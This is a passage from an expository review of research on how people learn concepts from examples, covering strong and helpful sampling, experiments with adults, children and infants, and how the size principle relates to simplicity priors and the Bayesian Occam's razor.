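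These 18 people and another 26 then saw pairs of marked points, supposedly from a teacher, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. Both groups drew rectangles that put two positive examples in the corners. A third group of 29 picked their own points and learned whether each was inside the rectangle. They showed no reliable preference for rectangles with positive examples in the corners. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because people who picked their own points also saw different points from the other groups.

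The learners' rectangles are weaker evidence for helpful selection than the teachers' clicks. As Shafto and colleagues acknowledge, strong sampling also predicts a fairly tight rectangle around two positive examples, though not quite as tight as helpful selection predicts.

Their second experiment separates the two assumptions better. It used 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, most of medium length. The researchers asked 28 Berkeley students to choose three cards that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. A random draw of three cards would produce that mix about 18% of the time.

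Another 84 people saw three cards and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong to the same category. Some read that an earlier participant had picked the cards to teach, and others read that the cards were a random sample. Separately, the researchers varied whether a teacher had actually chosen the cards or they had been drawn at random. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards generalized less widely. Strong sampling can't explain this difference, because both groups were told that the cards came from the category.

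The third experiment was about cause and effect. Its 86 participants learned about sets of three variables, such as "ziffing", in which switching on one variable would usually switch on others. Teachers chose two variables to switch on for a learner who couldn't see the connections. If two variables each caused the third, for instance, most teachers switched on one cause and then the other. Across the three kinds of structure, the model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.94 to 0.97. (There were only six possible pairs of choices for each structure, so high correlations are easier to get than they would be with a longer list.)

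Suppose a learner sees someone switch on the first of three variables twice, and all three come on both times. This evidence is ambiguous, because the first variable might cause both of the others directly, or it might cause the second, which causes the third. A teacher who wanted to show a chain would have switched on the second variable next, so the repetition suggests that the first causes both directly. People who believed a teacher had made the choices favored this answer more strongly than people who thought the choices came from someone still trying to work out the connections.

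Learners fit the model's predictions better when they had taught first. In the first experiment, people who had taught beforehand showed all three of the effects that the model predicts for learners, and people who had only learned showed two. In the third experiment, those who had taught showed all four predicted effects, and those who had only learned showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what a teacher would do is demanding, and that people who have just taught can draw on their memory of what they chose.

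### Options that somebody selected

In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) extend the idea from examples to choices. They propose that when another person presents a set of options, people treat the set as deliberately selected and use it to infer what the presenter thinks is important.

One experiment tested this with newspaper subscriptions. People could buy online access for $59, print for $125, or both for $125. Nobody has much reason to buy print alone at that price, but including that offer might suggest that print is worth having. One group saw all three offers. A second group saw the same three but read that the print-only offer had been left on the website by mistake, though they could still buy it. A third group saw just the online-only and combined offers.

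The results of this first experiment were weak. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant (p = 0.049), and comparisons restricted to the two main offers weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. In a second experiment, Colantonio and colleagues raised the online price to $99 and got a clearer result. The table leaves out the few people who bought print alone.

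| Print-only offer | Chose print and online together | Importance of print, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 18 of 30 | 52 |
| Accidental | 8 of 31 | 31 |
| Absent | 11 of 33 | 32 |

An accidental offer had about the same effect as no offer, as the intentional selection assumption predicts. But people may have ignored the offer and its price simply because they were told it was a mistake, which doesn't require thinking about anyone's goals. The study also has no true concept for the buyer to discover, so it can't show which likelihood people use when they learn from examples. It does provide some evidence, outside concept learning, that people care whether someone meant to show them what they see.

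### Separating helpfulness from strong sampling

Hayes and colleagues argue that researchers have often conflated strong sampling with helpful sampling, and cite Xu and Tenenbaum's work as an example. If "fep" meant dog, three random feps would seldom all be Dalmatians, and a helpful Mr. Frog would have chosen different breeds. Under either account, people should narrow their guess after seeing three Dalmatians, so finding that they do doesn't favor one account over the other. Xu and Tenenbaum's comparison between a teacher's examples and the learner's own has the same problem, because only the teacher both knew the concept and wanted to help.

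Hayes and colleagues suggest that people may draw inferences from a helpful teacher's choice of examples but otherwise be largely insensitive to how examples are sampled. This would fit Navarro and colleagues' bacteria problem, where there was no teacher and generalization barely tightened. It fits less well with their island experiment, where a helpful guide made no detectable difference.

The other side can reply that helpfulness includes strong sampling. A helpful teacher who shows only positive examples has to draw them from the concept, and the teaching model becomes strong sampling when α is 0. If so, experiments with a teacher do test strong sampling, but only in combination with the teacher's preference for helpful examples.

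An experiment can separate the effects of strong sampling and helpfulness by changing one and holding the other fixed. In the line-length experiment, every example came from the category, and only the story about a helper changed. The experiment showed that helpfulness matters in addition to strong sampling, but it couldn't show whether strong sampling matters by itself.

Testing whether people respond to how examples were sampled, rather than to a teacher's hints, requires examples that no one chose to be helpful. Hayes and colleagues told people about an island where a search had found 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". In one version the search covered only small birds, and in the other it covered only animals with plaxium blood. No one in either version was trying to teach anything. The size principle applies only to the second search, because it could have found a large bird with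 plaxium blood and didn't. People who read about that search were less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium blood. So people can take account of how a sample arose even without a teacher, at least when the instructions state the restriction.

Ransom proposes a further test, in which the person who supplies the examples wants to mislead the learner but isn't allowed to lie. Suppose the concept is {a, b, c}. An opponent would show a, since it belongs to all three sets from before. A learner who only assumes strong sampling would give {a} a probability of 0.55 and {a, b, c} only 0.18. A learner who thinks about the opponent's aims should suspect that a was chosen to mislead. Because the examples are true in either case, this kind of game can test whether people reason about the other person or only about which examples were possible.

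### What helpful selection asks of the teacher

The learner in the teaching model draws strong conclusions from little evidence because it relies on the teacher in several ways, any of which can fail.

A learner can draw conclusions from the examples a teacher leaves out only if the teacher knows the concept. A scientist testing bacteria doesn't yet know which temperatures kill them, so the temperatures missing from the results aren't a hint. Even preschool children seem to appreciate this. Shafto and colleagues report that children explore a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrates it, but not after someone who doesn't know how the toy works gives the same demonstration.

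The teacher must also want to inform. A newspaper that lists a print-only subscription may simply want to make the combined offer look cheap. Somebody may also have no interest in the learner at all. In the causal game, a person who just wants the third variable on can switch it on directly, which does little to show how the variables are connected. (People who demonstrate a task in order to teach it may behave quite differently from people who are just getting it done.)

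The teacher also needs a fairly accurate picture of the learner, including which hypotheses the learner is considering and how likely each one seems. Shafto and colleagues give this as a reason for the teacher to favour good examples without always choosing the best one, since the best choice for one learner may be a poor choice for another. It is easy to misjudge an audience, as in the research on résumés that Colantonio and colleagues cite. Applicants list minor achievements alongside major ones, expecting them to add up, but readers seem to take something closer to an average, so the minor achievements lower their opinion.

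A learner who wrongly assumes helpfulness can do worse than one who assumes random draws. Suppose the concept is {a, b, c} and the example is drawn from it at random. After seeing b, a learner who assumes strong sampling gives the true concept a probability of 0.40. One round of reasoning about a helpful teacher reduces this to 0.27, and repeating the reasoning to its fixed point reduces it to zero. A learner at the fixed point is certain after every example, but is wrong when the example is a or b, which happens two-thirds of the time.

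The line-length experiment created a milder version of this mistake. People generalized most narrowly when they saw randomly drawn cards but believed that a teacher had picked them. Random cards tend to bunch near the middle, and these people had reason to think that the cards marked out the whole category. A more careful learner could also infer how helpful the teacher is. Shafto and colleagues suggest extending their model in this way, so that the learner estimates α from the examples a person gives.

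## Whether people take account of how examples were chosen

To judge how helpful someone is being, a learner has to consider why that person chose these examples. Experimenters can test whether people do this by showing two groups the same examples and changing only how the examples were selected. A learner who reasons about selection should generalize further in one group than in the other, while a learner who always assumes weak sampling, or who only compares new items with stored examples, should generalize equally far in both.

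### A teacher's examples and the learner's own

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, taught adults and children a new word for unfamiliar objects, which came in broad kinds divided into narrower ones. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word named three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher named one object, and learners picked two more that they thought had the same name, with a sticker as a reward for being right. These learners all cautiously picked close matches, so both groups had three named objects of one narrow kind.

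Adults and children gave the word a narrower meaning when the teacher had chosen all three examples. The effects were very large, with a Cohen's d of 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, but the study included only 14 adults and 24 children. The plausible range for the adult effect was 0.01 to 2.97.

Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016). In their online version, each broad kind had 15 objects and each narrow kind had 5. If a teacher draws all three examples from the word's meaning, and all three belong to the narrow kind, the examples favour the narrow meaning by (15/5)³, or 27 to 1. If the learner picks the last two, the ratio is only 3 to 1, because a cautious learner would have picked close matches whatever the word meant, so only the teacher's example is evidence for the narrow meaning.

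| Version | People analysed | Cohen's d | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, teacher present only in the text | 195 | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.51 |
| Online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| In person | 31 | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.28 |
| Online, narrow kinds more uniform | 140 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 1.03 |
| Exact repeat of the previous version, preregistered | 347 | 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.99 |

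All five effects are in the same direction, but only the last two are statistically significant. Combining these experiments with the two original ones gives a d of 0.53, about a third of the original adult estimate. At that size, the odds of choosing the narrow meaning are roughly two and a half times as high when the teacher picks the examples.

Lewis and Frank warn against reading the table as a list of improvements that each made the effect stronger, because the last two experiments were identical and their results still differed by nearly as much as those of the first two. They do think uniform narrow kinds might help, since the size principle has less influence when the narrow kinds are hard to tell apart.

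The 0.53 may be an underestimate. Lewis and Frank had to drop learners who picked objects of a different narrow kind, because these learners had seen different examples. They dropped 63 in the largest experiment. These learners were probably the most willing to extend the word, and nobody in the teacher group was screened this way.

### Infants and squeaking balls

In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested 130 infants averaging 15 months old. Each infant saw a transparent-fronted box of 16 balls, either 12 blue and 4 yellow or the reverse. An experimenter took out one to three blue balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which made no sound, and counted how often the infant squeezed it in the next 30 seconds.

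The infant has to decide whether all the balls squeak or only the blue ones. If the experimenter is deliberately picking squeaky balls, the size principle applies. Three blue balls from the mostly yellow box then favour "only blue balls squeak" by (16/4)³, or 64 to 1. Three from the mostly blue box favour it by only (16/12)³, or 2.4 to 1. If the experimenter is picking balls without regard to whether they squeak, neither sample is evidence about whether the yellow ones do.

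| Box | Blue balls | How they left the box | Odds for "only blue", given that selection | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | 3 | Taken out by hand | 2.4 to 1 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow | 3 | Taken out by hand | 64 to 1 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow | 2 | Taken out by hand | 16 to 1 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow | 1 | Taken out by hand | 4 to 1 | 82% |
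| Mostly yellow | 3 | Shaken out | 1 to 1 | 76% |
| Mostly blue | 3 | Searched for with obvious care | 2.4 to 1 | 73% |

(The first four rows of odds assume strong sampling, since the experimenter gave no sign of how she was choosing.)

The most informative result is in the fifth row. The infants saw the same three blue balls leave the same mostly yellow box, but this time the experimenter turned the box over and let the balls fall out. Twice as many infants as before then tried to make the yellow ball squeak.

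The infants squeezed the yellow ball more after seeing one squeaking ball than after seeing three, so they weren't simply copying what they had seen most often. Longer exposure to blue balls didn't discourage them either, since 82% still squeezed the yellow ball after the experimenter squeezed a single blue ball six times.

Each group had only 15 to 17 infants. The difference between two balls and three was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a gradual decline is only suggestive. The last row is also weak evidence on whether a careful search makes infants more cautious, because strong sampling predicts a high rate of squeezing from a mostly blue box anyway, and the experimenter never searched carefully through the mostly yellow box. The infants may also have thought she was teaching them which balls squeak, and Gweon and colleagues point out that helpful selection would lead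 to the same broad predictions.

### Sentences that never occur

English speakers say both "I gave her the hat" and "I gave the hat to her". They say "I donated a hat to the shop" but not "I donated the shop a hat", and few children hear an adult explain that the second version is wrong. Children can learn this from the absence of such sentences only if they treat adult speech as a sample of the language.

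Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether adults treat a missing sentence form differently depending on where the sentences come from. In their first experiment, 22 people learned an invented language with four verbs and three possible word orders. The critical verb appeared 18 times in the first word order, where it was correct, 6 times in the third, where it was wrong, and never in the second. Another verb was correct in both the first and second orders and appeared equally often in each. If the critical verb behaved the same way, the chance that all 18 of its correct uses would have the first order would be about 1 in 262,000.

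All participants saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. To suggest strong sampling, one group read that the grammatical sentences came from an adult who always spoke correctly and the others from a child who always made mistakes. The other group guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned the answer, which gave them no reason to treat the grammatical sentences as a sample of anyone's speech.

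The group with the speakers overwhelmingly rejected the missing form, while most of the guessing group accepted it. Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference with 50 people and five verbs, and again with 80 people and a language in which some words could contract, the way "is not" becomes "isn't". All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The people who accepted the missing form had noticed that it was missing. When Hsu and Griffiths asked them to write their own sentences in the first experiment, they used it only 20% of the time, and the two groups did not differ reliably. They seem to have learned how often each form occurred without treating a form's absence as proof that it was an error.

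There are two reasons for caution. First, the guessing group was more lenient in general. In the first experiment, its members always accepted the verb that was correct in two orders, while the other group accepted it in those orders only 68% and 72% of the time, despite having seen both. Statistical tests indicate that the groups differed on the critical verb by more than this leniency would explain. Second, guessing with feedback and listening to speakers are different ways to learn, whatever people assume about sampling.

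The strong-sampling group saw ungrammatical sentences, so the experiment didn't test learning from positive examples alone. Hsu and Griffiths removed those sentences in a further experiment, which is the version closest to the problem the size principle is supposed to solve. The difference was then only marginally significant.

### Helpful and random premises

Adding a premise to an argument can make it stronger or weaker. Suppose someone learns that hawks have an unfamiliar property and wonders whether sparrows have it too. The property might belong to hawks only, to birds of prey or to all birds, with each equally likely at first. If somebody checked hawks without regard to the property, there is a one in three chance that sparrows have it. Learning that eagles have it as well rules out "hawks only" and raises the chance to one in two. But if a helpful teacher chose both examples, the choice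 of eagles suggests that the property is limited to birds of prey, because a teacher who meant all birds would probably have mentioned a duck or a sparrow instead.

Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Leaping to conclusions*, studied this reversal and found that an added example such as eagles can widen or narrow generalization, depending on whether people believe the examples are random or come from a helpful teacher. Fernbach had looked for this effect with lions, tigers and house cats.

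Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) asked a similar question about negative examples in *How do people learn from negative evidence?* A helpful teacher can use a negative example to show where a concept ends, so such examples do not always narrow generalization. By contrast, suppose someone checks animals without regard to some property, and the animals that have it are equally likely to be {dog}, {dog, cat} or {dog, cat, trout}. After we learn that dogs have the property, the chance that cats have it is 67%. Learning that trout lack it lowers this to 50%.

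With a helpful teacher, the negative example instead raises the chance that cats have the property. One round of the teaching model puts that chance at 30% if the teacher mentions only dogs, and 60% if she adds that trout lack the property. (These figures use the starting points that Shafto and colleagues chose for lessons without and with negative examples.) The chance rises because a teacher who meant only dogs would have done better to say that cats lack the property. Hayes and colleagues cite Voorspoels and colleagues' experiments as evidence that people combine positive and negative examples differently when they assume a helpful teacher.

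How examples were chosen should also affect how much their variety matters. People usually find an argument about all mammals more convincing if it starts from lions and cows than if it starts from lions and tigers. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, illustrate why sampling matters here with a list of 36 canine species and 5,000 mammals. If dogs and wolves are drawn at random from the animals with a property, these examples favour "canines" over "mammals" by about 20,000 to 1. Under weak sampling, they favour neither. Dogs and koalas fit only "mammals", however they were chosen. Similar examples should therefore limit generalization much more under strong sampling, which increases the advantage of varied examples.

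Hayes and colleagues tested this with 184 people online. Some read that the examples had been "deliberately chosen to best illustrate the variety of living things" with the property. Others read that a student had opened a book at random pages and noted the first three living things there. Everyone rated the same six arguments on a scale from 1 to 7, three with varied premises (such as dogs, rats and whales) and three with similar ones (such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels).

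Six further arguments, called fillers, made each story more believable. The fillers for the deliberate selection resembled the other arguments, while those for the random selection were a jumble. One of the random fillers had premises about chickens, condors and coconuts and a conclusion about all mammals, and four of the six included something that lacked the property.

The variety of the premises mattered more when people believed the premises had been chosen deliberately. The Bayes factor was 36, meaning the ratings were 36 times as probable if the selection story changed the effect of variety as if it did not. People who read about the student also gave higher ratings overall, 5.23 versus 4.33, as the model predicts. Even with deliberate selection, about 30% of people showed little or no preference for variety.

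This is good evidence that people respond to how examples are selected, but weaker evidence for strong sampling itself. The instructions told people that the examples illustrated variety, which comes close to stating the intended inference and describes a helpful teacher's choice more than a random draw. The fillers may also have affected the ratings directly, since an argument from rabbits to mammals probably seems stronger after one from coconuts to mammals.

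### Selection by property and by category

Studies can avoid the problem of the helpful teacher by using mechanical filters to select examples. Hayes and colleagues' island study, in which the search was for either small birds or animals with plaxium blood, followed a 2009 experiment by Lawson and Kalish. *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to cases in which the effect should grow, shrink or disappear.

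Their model treats selection as a filter on observations, so a missing observation counts as evidence only if the filter would have let it through.

In one experiment, 100 students learned about 20 small birds with plaxium blood, and half of the students also saw five other animals without it. If the 20 birds came from a search that covered only small birds, seeing the extra animals made students much more cautious about generalizing the property. If the search had covered only animals with plaxium blood, the evidence for any change was inconclusive (a Bayes factor of 1.4). This would be expected if students in that condition had already taken the absence of other animals from the sample as a sign that those animals lacked plaxium blood.

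A second experiment varied the number of examples, which tests the size principle more directly. In it, 225 people read online about a robot collecting rocks on a distant planet. One group read that the robot's claw was too small to pick up larger rocks. The other read that the robot used a camera to find rocks containing a valuable substance and collected the first ones it found. Both groups saw the same small rocks, all of which contained the substance, and rated whether larger rocks would contain it too.

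If half of the rocks with the substance were large, the camera would find only small ones about one time in 4 with two attempts, one in 64 with six, and one in 4,096 with twelve. Consistent with this, the two groups' ratings did not clearly differ after two rocks, but differed greatly after six and after twelve (Bayes factors of 0.47, about 2,700 and more than 10,000). This is some of the best evidence that people give more weight to missing examples as the sample grows when the selection rule makes that appropriate.

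The next prediction was that the choice between claw and camera should matter less if large rocks are rare, because the camera might then miss them even if they contain the substance. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people that one size was about six times as common as the other, and showed each of them nine small rocks. People took the rarity of large rocks into account in general, but the gap between claw and camera did not clearly shrink as predicted. Three similar experiments gave essentially the same result.

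The gap shrank in a final experiment with 423 people, in which the ratio was about 25 to 1 and an extra screen displayed it in two columns. Hayes and colleagues suggest that people had overlooked the shorter description. But they also changed the ratio, which matters too. With large rocks outnumbered 6 to 1, nine random rocks would all be small about 25% of the time, so the absence of large rocks would still be weak evidence that only small rocks contain the substance. At 25 to 1, all nine would be small about 70% of the time, so the absence of large rocks would be almost no evidence.

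People also seem to account for only some of what a filter hides. A camera that finds only rocks with the substance would never show a small rock without it, so the learner shouldn't be too sure that every small rock has it. The same applies to small birds and plaxium blood. Hayes and colleagues' model allows for such unseen cases, but people in the bird experiment were more confident that another small bird would have the property than the model predicted.

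### Why a story about selection may have little effect

Several of these experiments found an effect, whereas Navarro and colleagues' story about a helpful guide made no detectable difference. According to Hayes and colleagues, instructions combined with filler arguments have changed people's assumptions more effectively than a cover story alone. However, this comparison is between separate experiments that also differ in many other ways, including size.

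Still, instructions alone might not work, because a story about random selection can conflict with the examples that follow it. If someone opens a book about plants and animals at random, the result should often be a jumble, and some of the things should lack the property. A series of sets of three mammals, all with the property, looks deliberately chosen. The fillers give people a reason to believe that the selection was random.

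People must also remember the story while they look at the examples. In the rock experiments, they had to pass a short test on the instructions before starting. The bird experiments also built the selection rule into the procedure. People who had read about a search for small birds saw each bird before clicking to learn its blood type, while the others learned the blood type first.

Lewis and Frank note that people in any psychology experiment know that someone designed it, and may ask why that person is showing them these things. Participants who are told that the examples are random may doubt that the experimenter left them to chance. Even those who fully believe what they are told about how the examples were chosen need to recognize that it affects what the missing examples mean, which takes more effort than comparing the examples they can see.

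A weak effect of instructions therefore does not show that people ignore sampling in everyday life, where they can often see how examples arise. The infants, for instance, received no instructions and watched the balls fall out of the box. Likewise, a strong effect of instructions and fillers shows that people can take account of selection when an experimenter makes it hard to overlook, but does not show how often they think about it unprompted.

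### What people assume when nobody tells them

The infant experiments come closest to showing that strong sampling is the default assumption. When the experimenter simply reached in and took out the balls, infants did not behave as weak sampling predicts. Across the eight groups, the average number of squeezes correlated at 0.92 with the predictions of strong sampling and at −0.07 with those of weak sampling.

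But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.97, for a learner who starts out undecided between strong and weak sampling and uses the balls drawn to infer which is more likely. If this learner also considers "all the balls squeak" and "only blue balls squeak" equally likely at first, then after three blue balls from the mostly yellow box, the learner would be 97% sure that the experimenter was picking squeaky balls. After the same three from the mostly blue box, the learner would be only 63% sure.

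These two accounts are hard to tell apart in experiments with balls in boxes. In Gweon and colleagues' model, the ratio of support for "all the balls squeak" to support for "only blue balls squeak" is at most twice as high for the undecided learner as for the learner who assumes strong sampling. A difference that small would be difficult to detect with groups of about 15 infants.

Hsu and Griffiths suggest that people learning a language in the laboratory might assume strong sampling by default. In earlier experiments with invented languages, researchers told people only that they would learn from example sentences, and people still treated missing forms as evidence. Hsu and Griffiths say the suggestion remains tentative for children until someone tests whether they take account of how examples were chosen when they learn grammar.

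By contrast, when adults judged arguments about animals in Fernbach's experiment, the group without instructions was much closer to the weak-sampling group than to the strong-sampling group. Most of Navarro and colleagues' participants showed only a slight tendency towards strong sampling when they judged bacteria and flowers.

People may have no fixed default and instead infer from the situation how examples were chosen, which would reconcile these findings. A person who reaches into a box, or speaks a language, is probably choosing from some set on purpose, while a scientist who tests three temperatures is not choosing only from those at which the bacteria live. But this explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers measure what people believe about the selection separately from how far they generalize.

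It would also help to show three groups the same examples and tell one that sampling was strong, another that it was weak, and the third nothing about how the examples were chosen. Fernbach did this, but with only 41 students. Gweon and colleagues cued infants to weak sampling with one box and to strong sampling with the other, so no single set of balls allows the full comparison.

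## How the size principle differs from a simplicity prior

People may favour a narrow concept because of the size principle, but they may also have preferred it before they saw any examples. One likely preference is for simple concepts. A simplicity prior expresses this preference by giving more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. It is easy to confuse with the size principle, partly because writers call both Occam's razor.

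### Size and description length

Size is the number of items in a set, and description length is how much someone has to say to pick that set out from all the others. The table gives a concept on the numbers 1 to 100 for each combination of size and description length.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Small set (6 members) | powers of two | 2, 8, 16, 37, 64 and 95 |
| Large set (50 members) | even numbers | even numbers, with 7, 23 and 61 in place of 8, 24 and 62 |

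The two concepts in the top row both contain 16, 8, 2 and 64, and both have six members. The size principle therefore gives them the same likelihood, 1/1,296, and their likelihoods would stay equal however many examples fitted both. If people strongly prefer "powers of two", that preference must come from the prior.

Smaller sets often have longer descriptions, because adding a condition or an exception lengthens the description and usually shrinks the set. "Powers of two except 32" has one fewer member than "powers of two" but takes more words. Size can also change while description length stays the same, as when raising the limit of the number game from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the size of "even numbers" by ten without changing its description.

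Description length depends on the language of the description, much as size depends on which items the learner counts. A learner who already has the idea of a power can describe "powers of two" briefly, while one who must build it out of repeated doubling needs a longer description. In *Bayesian concept learning*, a set of teaching notes on Tenenbaum's work, Murphy (2007) points out that a child and a mathematics professor would bring different priors to the number game, and probably different lists of hypotheses. Leaving a hypothesis off the list is the same as giving it a prior of zero.

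Tenenbaum's own prior gives all 33 mathematical rules the same probability and doesn't measure description length. It favors simplicity mainly by leaving complicated rules out. Tenenbaum dismissed "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as logically possible but psychologically implausible, and his list includes no such rule. Murphy's simplified version of the prior, however, gives each mathematical rule about 250 times the probability of each interval. He calls this a preference for compact rules and notes that it is independent of the likelihood's bias toward small sets.

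### A score in bits

Both quantities can be put on one scale by measuring them in bits. Suppose a hypothesis with a description of L(h) bits has a prior proportional to 2^(−L(h)), so that each extra bit halves its probability. Under strong sampling, n examples that fit h have a likelihood of (1/|h|)^n. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm to base 2 gives a score:

score(h) = L(h) + n × log2 |h|

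The concept with the lowest score is the most probable, and a concept that scores one bit lower than another is twice as probable. The first term is fixed before any examples are seen, while the second grows with every example. The score is also the length of a message that describes the concept and then identifies each example among its members, since it takes log2 |h| bits to single out one item among |h|.

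The next table scores four hypotheses on the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. The description lengths are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many bits these descriptions take up in people's minds. The bare list takes 27 bits because each of its four numbers takes about 6.6 bits to pick out of 100. The words "except 32" take 10 bits, 6.6 for the number and a little over 3 for marking it as an exception.

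| Hypothesis | Members | Description (bits) | Four examples (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 3 | 22.6 | 25.6 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 8 | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 18 | 9.3 | 27.3 |
| Just 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 27 | 8.0 | 35.0 |

A learner who considers only size looks only at the fourth column and picks the bare list. This learner never generalizes, because the smallest set that contains the examples is always the examples themselves. Each new number adds one member to the learner's guess, whereas a Bayesian learner usually starts with a wide guess and narrows it as examples accumulate.

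A learner who considers only simplicity (the third column) picks "even numbers". Those values make "even numbers" 32 times as probable as "powers of two" before any examples, and the ratio stays the same after any number of examples, provided that all of them are powers of two. Murphy makes the more general point that weak sampling, even with an informative prior, doesn't reliably lead to the true concept, however many positive examples there are.

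With both terms included, "powers of two" is ahead of "even numbers" by 7.2 bits, or about 150 to 1, after all the examples. After 16 alone, "even numbers" is ahead by about 4 to 1, but a second power of two puts "powers of two" ahead by about 2 to 1.

The result does depend on the costs. If the learner had to build "powers of two" from scratch at 16 bits, "even numbers" would still be narrowly ahead after four examples and would fall behind on the fifth. In general, a smaller hypothesis h1 that costs ΔL more bits to describe than h2 overtakes it once

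n > ΔL / log2(|h2| / |h1|).

For "powers of two" against "even numbers", each example is worth log2(50/6), or 3.06 bits, so the smaller set soon makes up the difference. For "powers of two except 32" against "powers of two", each example is worth only log2(6/5), or 0.263 bits. Paying off the 10 extra bits takes 39 draws without a 32. (Thirty-eight draws fall short by a few thousandths of a bit.)

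It seems sensible for the learner to wait for 39 draws without 32 before believing that 32 is an exception. If the program accepts every power of two, 39 draws will all miss 32 only about once in 1,200 attempts, so the learner will rarely believe in an exception that isn't there. If the program does reject 32, the learner will eventually find out. A learner using only the size principle would prefer the exception as soon as it fitted the first example, while a learner using only the simplicity prior would never prefer it.

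### The Bayesian Occam's razor

The preference for small sets is a special case of the Bayesian Occam's razor. The probabilities a model assigns to all the data sets it could produce must sum to 1. A flexible model spreads this total over many data sets, so it assigns less to the one observed.

Suppose a coin comes up heads six times in ten flips. In one model, the coin is fair, so the particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In a second model, the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. One of those values, 0.6, fits better than the fair coin and would give the sequence a probability of 1 in 837. But the second model averages over all the values, most of which fit badly, and the average is 1 in 2,310. The data therefore favour the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. If all ten flips had been heads, they would have favoured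 the second model by 93 to 1.

This calculation doesn't use description length, and the two models can start with equal priors. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) distinguishes two forms of Occam's razor. Someone comparing models can give the simpler one a higher prior, which is a subjective choice, or keep the priors equal and let the ratio of the models' likelihoods penalize the more flexible one. Following the physicist David MacKay, the book holds that the second form is built into Bayesian inference.

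The size principle is this second razor applied to hypotheses that are sets, where every member of a set is equally likely to be drawn as an example. "Even numbers" spreads its probability over 50^4, or 6.25 million, possible sequences of four examples, while "powers of two" spreads the same total over only 1,296.

The Bayesian Occam's razor also applies when the sets are the same size. Suppose one program picks uniformly from the 50 even numbers up to 100, while a second picks uniformly from the six powers of two among them 90% of the time and picks some other even number the rest of the time. Both can produce the same 50 numbers, so counting members can't distinguish them. But the second gives each power of two a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the first, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour it by 7.5^4, or about 3,200 to 1.

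### Whether the size principle is Occam's razor

Some authors equate the size principle with Occam's razor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2020), a review of simulations in which a population comes to agree on a word, does so when describing Tenenbaum's model, on the grounds that the size principle favors the simplest hypotheses.

If "simple" means "short to describe", the claim is false. The bare list is the smallest of the four sets above but has the longest description. The claim also fails in their own application, where the hypotheses are rectangles. Specifying any rectangle takes four numbers, two for its position and two for its sides, so a small rectangle is no simpler in this sense than a large one, even though the size principle favors the small one.

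It is easy to confuse small hypotheses with simple ones, as Murphy's notes show. Murphy calls the size principle a form of Ockham's razor and illustrates it with "even numbers" and "multiples of 10", saying that more data make the simpler hypothesis more likely. The data in the example favour "multiples of 10", which is smaller but not obviously simpler, and many people would call "even numbers" the simpler idea. Murphy later notes that the less natural "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two", so the size principle doesn't always favour the simpler hypothesis, unless "simple" just means "small".

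The claim is close to correct if "simple" means "compatible with few data sets". In that sense, the size principle is one case of the Bayesian Occam's razor, though not equivalent to it, as the example of two programs with the same 50 numbers shows.

The sampling assumption gives a further reason to distinguish the size principle from a simplicity prior. A simplicity prior is the same under strong and weak sampling, while the size term disappears under weak sampling. The Bayesian razor still applies under weak sampling, but a hypothesis then only has to predict whether a given number belongs to the concept, and "even numbers" and "powers of two" both predict with certainty that 16 does. Neither spreads its probability over several answers, so the razor penalizes neither.

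The two preferences also need different justifications. The size principle follows from the laws of probability once the learner assumes strong sampling. A preference for short descriptions needs another argument, and computational learning theory offers one based on counting. Few hypotheses are short, so a short one that fits a lot of data probably doesn't fit by luck. For example, at most 256 hypotheses have descriptions of exactly 8 bits. A hypothesis that misclassifies a tenth of all items has about 1 chance in 38,000 of classifying 100 random items correctly. The chance that any of the 256 is that bad and still classifies all 100 correctly is therefore below 1%.

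*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that a theorem of this kind comes close to justifying Occam's razor mathematically. It also credits the philosopher Agustín Rayo with observing that some interpretations of the razor have nothing to do with description length, such as preferring a theory because it assumes that fewer things exist.

The counting argument requires some of the 100 items to fall outside the concept. It therefore fails when all the examples are positive, which is when the size principle is most useful. In that case, the hypothesis "every number from 1 to 100" classifies every item correctly and has a very short description, but it may be badly wrong. The learner needs something else to count against the widest hypotheses, and under strong sampling the size term does.

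### What a prior can imitate

In an experiment, a preference that comes from the prior can look exactly like one that comes from the likelihood. Navarro and colleagues worked this out for intervals on a scale. An interval takes two numbers to describe whatever its length, so description length is no help here, but a learner might still expect short intervals or long ones. They express such expectations with a family of priors,

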